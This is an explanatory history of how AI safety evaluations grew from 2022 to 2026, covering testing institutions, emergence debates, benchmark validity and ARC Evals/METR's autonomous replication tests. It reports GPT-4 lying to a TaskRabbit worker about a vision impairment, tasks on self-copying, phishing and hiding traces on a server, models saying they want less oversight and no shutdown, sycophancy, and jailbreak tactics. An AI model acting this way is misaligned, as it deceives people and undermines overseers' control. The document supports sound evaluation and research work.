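# The institutions and funding behind the rise of AI evaluations

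## What is an AI safety evaluation, and who was doing it in 2022?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model could do serious harm or tends to behave in harmful ways. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from very large amounts of text and can write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. These abilities emerge during training rather than being programmed one by one, and developers often discover only afterwards what a new model can do.

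At the start of 2022, only a few people were testing language models for catastrophic dangers. By the end of 2025, Britain and the United States had government institutes to do this testing, leading developers had tied their release rules to test results, and the European Union had written model evaluation into law. The people behind this growth had scientific, political and practical reasons, often all at once.

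### The main terms, with one example

In one test of AI models, a tester gives a language model access to a computer and instructs it to find a password stored in the file system. A small program sends the model the goal and a list of possible actions. The model replies with a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model reports a password or stops without finding one. According to a 2024 review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis, this was the easiest of twelve tasks that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used in 2023, and all four systems it tested succeeded.

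The *evaluation* consists of the task, the conditions (which commands the model may use, how many attempts it gets) and the scoring (whether it reported the right password). A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For example, a benchmark could consist of two hundred file searches of varying difficulty, run in the same way on every model.

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do something that enables serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. It can include tasks that are harmless in themselves, such as finding a password, if they are steps towards doing so. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of a local environment,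 earn money and run further copies of AI systems. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that its goals go wrong. A tester can therefore classify a model as highly dangerous without knowing how it is inclined to behave.

A *propensity evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, the tester might ask the model to tidy up some log files, one of which contains an administrator's password, and see whether the model uses the password without being told to. Shevlane and colleagues call this an "alignment evaluation". Convergence Analysis describes it as testing what the AI *would* do, rather than what it *can* do.

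Propensity is harder to test than capability. A model that leaves the password alone may be well behaved, or it may not have worked out what the password opens. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists confusing propensity with capability among the common faults of such tests, along with relying on hypothetical "what would you do" questions. Shevlane and colleagues similarly worried that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

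*Red teaming* is a looser term than either. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, borrows a definition in which people adopt an attacker's mindset and search for flaws. If the model refuses to break into a stranger's email account, for example, a red teamer might pose as the owner or split the request into innocent-looking pieces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this ability to adapt to the system being tested as red teams' main advantage over benchmarks. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

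Red teaming is also poorly suited to producing statistics. It often provides what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls an "existence proof", evidence that a failure can happen, without measuring how often it does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that red teamers usually stop once harmful text appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. Red teaming has still become an established part of risk assessment, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as a pillar.

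The last term is *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gave one of Meta's models the same multiple-choice test in three formats, and its accuracy was 79.1%, 54.8% or 30.2% depending on the format. On another test, that model and one of Anthropic's were nearly equal in one format and almost 40 points apart in another.

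Such errors make a comparison between products unfair, and in a safety test they can make a dangerous model look safe. The model in the password example might get stuck halfway and fail, even though a small hint in the program around it would have let it finish. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, reported a similar case in 2022, in which a prompt along the lines of "Am I confused?" was often enough to get a stuck model moving again.

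People in the field do not use these words consistently. One example is "uplift", the help that AI gives a person attempting something. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers at RAND, an American think tank, use it for any gain in human performance, the British government's institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, uses it for differences between versions of a model. Officials who want to combine results from several organisations must therefore first check that the studies measured the same thing.

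### Who tested what in 2022

In 2022, developers tested their models mainly for performance and offensive output. That March, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described new measures of toxicity and in-house classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. OpenAI also admitted that it had wrongly predicted how people would misuse its models. It had prepared for political disinformation but found, among other things, spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Academic benchmarks helped only to a limited extent because they often did not reflect the problems that staff saw in practice, and many of the risks remained "hard to measure".

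Red teaming had much the same focus. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developer Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and told them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The researchers did not know what expertise their workers had, which would matter far more for judging instructions for a nerve agent than for judging an insult. They also reported that they were often unsure how to proceed, even after a literature review, and published their methods in the hope that the field would develop shared standards.

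Universities concentrated on breadth. At Stanford, Liang and colleagues built HELM, a benchmark that scored 30 models on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, with extra tests for risks such as disinformation and copyright. Even ordinary comparisons between models had been difficult before HELM, because the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios and some prominent models had no scenarios in common. HELM did not cover PaLM or Gopher, two of the strongest models from Google and DeepMind.

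A good average score is also weak evidence of safety. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, gives the example of a medical system whose output is good in 99.9% of cases and harmful in the remaining 0.1%. Such a system would do extremely well on a benchmark but be unacceptable as a product.

Outsiders rarely saw a model before its release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month to test it. It eventually recruited more than 50, in fields from fairness to chemistry and nuclear risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its selection favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries and risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. Everyone else had to wait until the model's release in March 2023. Afterwards, the Federation of American Scientists observed in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* that developers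 were mostly free to decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release.

In 2022, the researchers who worried most about catastrophe were mostly working on things other than evaluations. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, covers 24 groups and projects in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. These groups and projects usually focused on methods and theory, such as learning human values, reading the inner workings of neural networks, game theory, and the mathematics of agency. About four of the 24 involved building evaluations or benchmarks.

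The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was one of these, and it was new to the work. Early in 2022, its *ARC is hiring!* described a centre "focused on theoretical research" with two research staff. By July, Beth Barnes (2022), in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, was offering $50 an hour to three to ten contractors, who would join three or four others in testing by hand whether models could gain money and copy themselves. A commenter on the post welcomed the project because most effort in AI safety seemed to go into arguments for expecting disaster and highly theoretical ideas for avoiding it. The project, which later became METR, said on an early web page that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

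Some people in the field doubted that evaluations were a good use of time. Larsen thought there was about a 70% chance that AI abilities would jump too quickly for such tests to help. Even if abilities grew more slowly, Larsen expected the difficulty would be getting developers to slow down in response to a result. Lifland was more enthusiastic, partly because a vivid demonstration might win over sceptical engineers.

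Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Roughly 100 of the 600 worked at the three organisations it classes under "Evals" (METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute), all of which it dates to 2023. These figures are rough guesses based on team pages and LinkedIn profiles. The "Evals" count also leaves out evaluation work at organisations classed under other labels, including ARC's 2022 project, so there was some evaluation work before 2023, though very little.

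### The actors and the dates

Five groups recur in the history that followed. Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models they did not build. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models and decide which outsiders get access. From 2023, developers also published commitments to add safeguards if a model reached a stated level of ability. Governments set up their own institutes to test models. Lawmakers in the European Union, and later in some American states, passed laws requiring testing or the disclosure of safety practices. Philanthropic funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work outside companies and governments.

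| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | OpenAI reports that academic benchmarks often miss the misuse it sees in practice |
| July 2022 | ARC advertises for contractors to test whether models could seek power |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts to recruit outside experts |
| November 2022 | Stanford publishes HELM; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and reports a preliminary test by ARC |
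| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues propose evaluations for extreme risks |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its responsible scaling policy |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which obliges developers of the most powerful models to share red-team results with the government |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes; Open Philanthropy invites proposals for benchmarks of AI agents |
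| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| September 2025 | California enacts a law on safety disclosure by frontier developers |

### How to tell the pressures apart

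OpenAI seems to have faced a measurement problem before the funding or the policy arrived. It complained about benchmarks in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed and well before any government had an AI safety institute. Shevlane and colleagues found in 2023 that very few evaluations deliberately targeted extreme risks, although in a 2022 survey 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

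The problem was real, but that does not explain why people chose testing as the response. They may have chosen it because it was cheap, or because nobody with power objected. Convergence Analysis cites a 2023 survey in which 98% of the experts agreed that leading developers should carry out risk assessments, dangerous capability evaluations, outside audits and red teaming before release. Agreement that broad may reflect a strong case for testing, but it may also reflect how little testing required of anyone compared with a halt to training.

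In 2025 a new American administration revoked its predecessor's order, and both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Whether a testing programme continued after these changes is some evidence of whether it had users who needed the results or depended on the politics of the time. The evidence is imperfect, because budgets and staff can keep a programme going for years after its purpose has gone.

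An organization could have more than one motive for this work. In a 2022 hiring notice describing its evaluations project, the Alignment Research Center listed scientific aims, such as learning how far models were from being dangerous. It also hoped for metrics that developers could build commitments around, and for "scary demos" that might be useful if people were underestimating the models. OpenAI presented its safety work as a duty and remarked in the same document that customers much preferred the resulting models.

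Stated reasons like these are evidence, and both organisations were fairly candid. But people tend to give reasons that suit their audience, and some have an interest in the results. Reiter points out that AI companies fund a lot of the research on evaluation and want their own systems to do well. We also have to consider what an organisation paid for, when it started, and what it did after an unwelcome result.

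## Which scientific problems made researchers want better tests?

In February 2022, a month before OpenAI complained about academic benchmarks, researchers at Anthropic described a more general problem. Developers could predict how well their next language model would perform on average, but not what it would be able to do. Over the next year and a half, other researchers found a cheap way to test how models behave, and a group from several institutions argued for tests of catastrophic risks. Some of these arguments have held up better than others.

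### Smooth training and sudden abilities

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that loss falls very regularly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, which makes the investment less risky.

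Particular skills are harder to predict than a model's overall performance. Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The small versions gave little reason to expect that a larger one would be able to add. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

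Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues argued that harmful abilities could appear in the same way. They also worried that an ability might go unnoticed until somebody typed the right input. AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, was meant for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic. From the start, Ganguli and colleagues addressed this scientific argument partly to policymakers and funders.

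Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined the phenomenon: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of its examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on its surroundings. Given one worked example, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the model's basic design and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design, after being trained with about five times as much computation as the largest of those models.

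The developers had therefore blamed the model's design when the problem was its size. A safety tester could similarly mistake a model's failure at a dangerous task for a lasting limit. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of other tasks on which the largest models still did no better than chance, and suggested that new abilities were most likely to appear on these tasks.

### Were the jumps real?

In 2023, three researchers at Stanford offered a simpler explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose that a task has *n* steps and that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole task right is *p* to the power *n*. For a task with ten steps, this gives:

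| Chance of getting one step right (*p*) | Average number of steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right (*p*¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The number of correct steps rises steadily, while the chance of a perfect answer stays close to zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. Plotting only perfect answers would therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 such tasks, the weakest model in the table would score exactly zero about nine times in ten. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

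They then checked the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong sums, the jump became a gradual slope. Even the small versions did better than chance when they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions. They also looked at the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules that give either full marks or none. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

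Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They had warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss improved while scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not need to get a long string of steps right, and because the smooth loss curve did not let them predict when a score would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the multiple-choice jumps well, since a model gets no credit on a question until it ranks the right option first, however close it has come, but their account helps less with predicting when jumps will happen.

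Their paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported cases look like mirages. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, suggesting that people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities, but Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities. The debate continued in 2025, when the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reviewed evidence of abrupt improvements on particular tasks and devoted a section to whether emergent abilities really exist.

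For safety, the strict score is often the one that matters. If an attack fails unless all ten steps work, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 99% goes from completing the attack about one time in ten to about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests that testers might get some warning, since scoring each step separately could show progress well before the first complete success. But testers first have to identify the steps and build a test for them. Both sides of this debate therefore gave developers a reason to test more and in finer detail.

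### Behaviour tests written by a model

Researchers also wanted to know how models tend to behave, but writing test questions by hand took time and money, which limited the number of behaviours they could test. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the questions instead.

For their main set of tests, the researchers described a type of person, such as someone who "is agreeable", and had a model write statements that this person would agree with and others they would reject. A second model estimated how likely each statement was to be in the correct group, and the researchers kept up to 500 of the statements rated most likely to be correct from each group. They then asked the model being tested whether it would say each statement, and counted how often its yes-or-no answers matched those expected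 of the person described.

Using this method and variations on it, they produced 154 sets of questions about politics, religion, ethics, personality, social bias and the risks of advanced AI. Crowdworkers checked samples from 133 of the sets and judged about 95% of the labels correct. More complicated tests took more work, and the team spent 40 hours on a pipeline that expanded a 60-sentence test of gender bias to 3,000 sentences.

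The researchers gave these questions to Anthropic models of seven sizes. They also varied the amount of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. One finding was *sycophancy*, a tendency to repeat the user's opinion. When a question about philosophy or language technology research came with a short biography of a user who held a certain view, the largest models sided with that user more than 90% of the time. Models with no RLHF did this about as often, so RLHF had neither caused the sycophancy nor removed it.

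More RLHF also made models more likely to say that they wanted less human oversight and did not want to be shut down. It had good effects too, such as weaker gender bias and less agreement with the idea that the end justifies the means. The bad results drew the attention of people who feared *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing some other goal. Evan Hubinger said in a post also called *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that he and others had earlier proposed many of these behaviours as preconditions for deceptive alignment. Hubinger co-wrote the study, so he was not a neutral judge of its importance.

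The study measured models' statements, and Perez and colleagues warn that a model may produce "I desire wealth" simply because such sentences are common in its training text. The model that wrote the questions could also misunderstand its instructions. When asked for statements that would separate people who share the philosopher Derek Parfit's views from those who don't, it produced "I support slavery", which nearly everyone would reject. A model also cannot write a good exam on something it does not understand, so the method suits tests of behaviour better than tests of ability.

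The result on sycophancy has held up well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models, including ones from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba, and found that the more capable ones were generally more sycophantic. This is useful support because Perez and colleagues had studied only Anthropic's models.

### A proposal for testing extreme risks

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, combined these lines of work into a single proposal. It opens by noting that general-purpose models tend to show abilities that are hard to forecast, citing Ganguli and colleagues. It also recommends automated question-writing as a way to test behaviour in many settings, citing Perez and colleagues. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an author of all three papers.

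Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers may create a dangerous ability without trying to, and that people could then misuse it or the model could apply it harmfully without anyone asking. Developers and regulators could limit these extreme risks only if they knew which models had such abilities, and existing tests, which covered things like bias and toxicity, would not reveal this. The researchers defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society.

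Shevlane and colleagues wanted two kinds of test because the results would support different decisions. A dangerous capability evaluation would help a developer decide how much protection a model needs against misuse and theft. If the model was highly capable of harm, the developer would also need very strong evidence from propensity evaluations that it would behave well before releasing it. They expected this evidence to be harder to get, because a model has to behave well across a huge range of situations, most of which no tester will think of.

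"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommended that developers begin testing before the main training run by examining smaller models for early signs of danger. They would repeat the tests at intervals during the run, and delay or pause it if the results were bad enough. Outside researchers and auditors would get access before release, and testing would continue afterwards because users find new ways to use a model. Some of this work had already begun. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

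Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others came from the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Collective Intelligence Project, Mila (an AI institute in Quebec), and the universities of Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge and Montreal. The group included people who knew the models well and people who would run or commission the proposed tests. Several stood to gain influence if the tests were widely adopted. Their recommendations would still have placed burdens on developers, including mandatory outside audits and pauses in training.

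The paper describes several weaknesses of testing. Abilities that appear suddenly are a reason to test, but they also undermine the plan to look for warnings in smaller models. Testers may not foresee how a disaster would happen. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only because of that. Developers might train a model to pass the tests, which the researchers compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and people might put too much trust in a pass. The researchers conclude that testing is necessary but not sufficient, though a company or government in a hurry could easily overlook the second point.

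### Agreement about scores, disagreement about danger

Many well-informed people did not share these fears. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, wanted to learn whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. From June to October it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants, experts on the risks and "superforecasters" who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write persuasive arguments.

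The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not on short-range questions such as scores on AI benchmarks. People could therefore expect similar test results over the next few years and still disagree greatly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The institute followed up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes this as an attempt to find out what was driving the disagreement.

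By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters did about equally well on them overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, which is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress. But because neither group predicted the short term better than the other, the results don't show which was right about the danger.

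The tournament helps to explain why ordinary benchmarks could not settle the argument. To change minds, a test would have to measure something that both sides had accepted, before seeing the result, as a step towards catastrophe. The tournament did not start the work on evaluations, however. The Alignment Research Center was already hiring contractors during the tournament, and the institute published the results only in July 2023, after Shevlane and colleagues' paper.

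### Do safety tests measure safety?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, examined whether safety benchmarks commonly fail at this because they just measure how capable a model is in general. If so, a developer could train a bigger model, get a higher "safety" score and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

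The researchers gathered the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and used a standard statistical technique (principal component analysis) to find the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. That combination explained about 71% of the variation among chat models, and it gave each model a general capability score. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the exact reverse. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

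| What the benchmark should reward | Benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to get round safety training | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
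| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA, were closely tied to general capability. Some benchmarks seem to have stopped measuring a separate property over time. ANLI, a set of questions designed to trip up the models of its day, may once have measured robustness to tricky input, but by 2024 models' results on it closely followed their overall ability. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for presenting scores on part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, despite warnings from the benchmark's creators, who had included that part as an ordinary question-answering comparison.

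A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may be less prone to repeat misconceptions, which is good for their users. But Ren and colleagues argue that a problem of this kind will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will not. A low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good, since a test full of random noise would also have one. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, because they found that intuitive arguments predicted it poorly.

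Dangerous capability tests are different because we should expect their results to follow general capability. WMDP, for example, asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that higher meant safer, and found that more capable models did worse in all three of its subjects. The biosecurity scores followed training computation even more closely, with a rank correlation of −91.1%. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that abilities are unpredictable, at least for this sort of knowledge. One could largely guess the order of the models from how much computation went into training them, though not, from the order alone, when any of them would become dangerous.

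### What can a score rule out?

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it was released in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, the best models solved 94%, as the writer Benjamin Todd recorded in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

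Saturation of a mathematics benchmark is mainly a nuisance, because somebody has to write harder problems, but in safety testing it can remove the argument that a release decision depends on. Suppose a certain cyberattack requires first finding a flaw in the target's software. If a model cannot find such flaws even when testers try hard to bring out its full ability, they have good reason to think it could not carry out the attack alone. If the model does find them, the testers can no longer use this test to rule out the danger. They also haven't shown that the model could carry out the attack, since it might still fail at a later stage.

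The evidence from tests gets weaker just as models become more worrying. A high score on WMDP shows that a model can answer questions about dangerous biology, but not that it could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Testers then need longer and more realistic studies, which cost far more than a multiple-choice test. Anthropic later had this difficulty when it could not clearly tell whether its models had crossed some of its own thresholds.

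Shevlane and colleagues recommended tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that people could see a model approaching a dangerous level of ability before it got there. METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, is one later attempt at such a scale. It can postpone saturation, but somebody still has to supply longer tasks as models improve.

Even careful elicitation can miss an ability. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved some problems much better when prompted to write out its intermediate steps. To rule out a danger, testers must therefore assume that nobody will soon find a much better way to use the same model. That assumption is hardest to defend when a developer has published the model's parameters, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

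A model can also pass a test of single replies and still fail over a longer conversation. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reviews studies in which attackers spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages and used the model's refusals to decide what to try next. Models that store memories between sessions have a further problem, since false or malicious content from one conversation can affect a later one. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but no new measurements, and they do not claim to know how common these failures are in ordinary use. They recommend that testers follow whole interactions over time, which is slower and more expensive than scoring one answer at a time.

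## How did ARC Evals and METR build a practice of outside testing?

By the time Shevlane and colleagues recommended in May 2023 that outsiders test models before release, a small team in Berkeley had already tried it. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started the team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, had founded the year before. The team, which took the name ARC Evals, separated from ARC in late 2023 and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that December.

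ARC Evals described its project as "largely siloed" from ARC's theoretical work. Christiano advised it, as did Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. By 2023 the team was evaluating models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said that it was not arguing for faster or slower AI progress and wanted to find out when people could safely use AI. But it held that if an AI brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the company that makes it should not be the only one to decide on its release.

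### Why the team chose autonomous replication

Nobody can test directly whether a model would cause a catastrophe, so the team looked for an ability that would make a catastrophe much harder to rule out and that it could test on an ordinary computer. It chose autonomous replication, which is an AI's ability to keep itself running on a rented server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

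A model that cannot replicate autonomously runs only where people choose to run it, and they can switch it off. Once a model gains this ability, the people judging its dangers have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do a lot of damage at that scale. ARC Evals hoped that "this model cannot replicate autonomously" could serve as a simple argument for a model's safety that outsiders could check by experiment.

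The argument covers only some of the dangers. A model that cannot rent a server might still help someone make a weapon, and ARC Evals acknowledged that future tests would have to cover more kinds of threat. But testing these steps was a reasonable place for a few people to start, because most of them involve using a computer and a tester can see whether each one worked.

### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 as part of the red teaming it began in August 2022. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, describes the test in about a page. GPT-4 by itself only produces text, so ARC connected it to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, copy itself and protect itself against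 shutdown.

The team broke this question into smaller tasks, which included phishing a particular person (sending a deceptive message to get a password), installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible plans, hiding traces of activity on a server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

The best-known episode of the test took place on TaskRabbit. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on the site. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted it to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

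The team had a larger part in this episode than many people suggested when they retold it as the story of an AI that had decided to trick a human. Hiring people through TaskRabbit was on the team's list of tasks, so GPT-4 did not come up with the general idea of paying a person for help, and it wrote out its reasoning because it was prompted to. But it did come up with the excuse itself. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie in the middle of a task, but much weaker evidence about how often it would do so if nobody had set up the situation.

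The team concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it had tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. OpenAI called these experiments preliminary and noted that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task) and never had the final version that OpenAI released. OpenAI added that the final version had improvements, such as handling longer text, that were relevant to some of the weaknesses ARC had found.

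The test was modest but had a lot of influence, partly because it set a precedent. A leading developer had let an outside group look for a catastrophic ability before release and had published the result, and anyone asking another company for the same access could cite that. Later evaluators could also use the list of what ARC had lacked to decide what to ask for. The CAPTCHA story gave journalists and officials an example they could understand without knowing anything about language models.

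The test probably had little effect on the release of GPT-4. OpenAI had made no public promise about what it would do if the model succeeded.

### The study of autonomous replication

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a later report, explained the team's methods more fully. The team tested four agents, each made of a language model and a program that let it act. Three used GPT-4, including one with the early version that outside red teamers had received, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. All four could run commands on a computer, and all but the simplest could also browse the web and hand parts of the work to new copies of themselves.

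Kinniment and colleagues also widened the ability they were testing to "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this ability if it can make money, use it to get computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. They did not require the system to be able to steal its own parameters from its developer, because they wanted a result that would still hold if someone else had already stolen them.

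Each agent attempted twelve tasks, for 48 runs in all. The easiest was the password search described earlier. Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service, and finding the email addresses of two people who had recently joined a company. The hardest were carrying out a complete phishing attack and retraining an open model to handle longer text. A person scored every run as complete, partially complete or not complete, following rules written for that task. For example, an agent asked to list the ten most-read BBC articles got partial credit for finding any correct headline.

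The researchers meant all twelve tasks to be easier than real replication, so that an agent capable of it would pass most or all of them. The agents they tested often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they completed only the easiest tasks and did not recover from difficulties in the harder ones.

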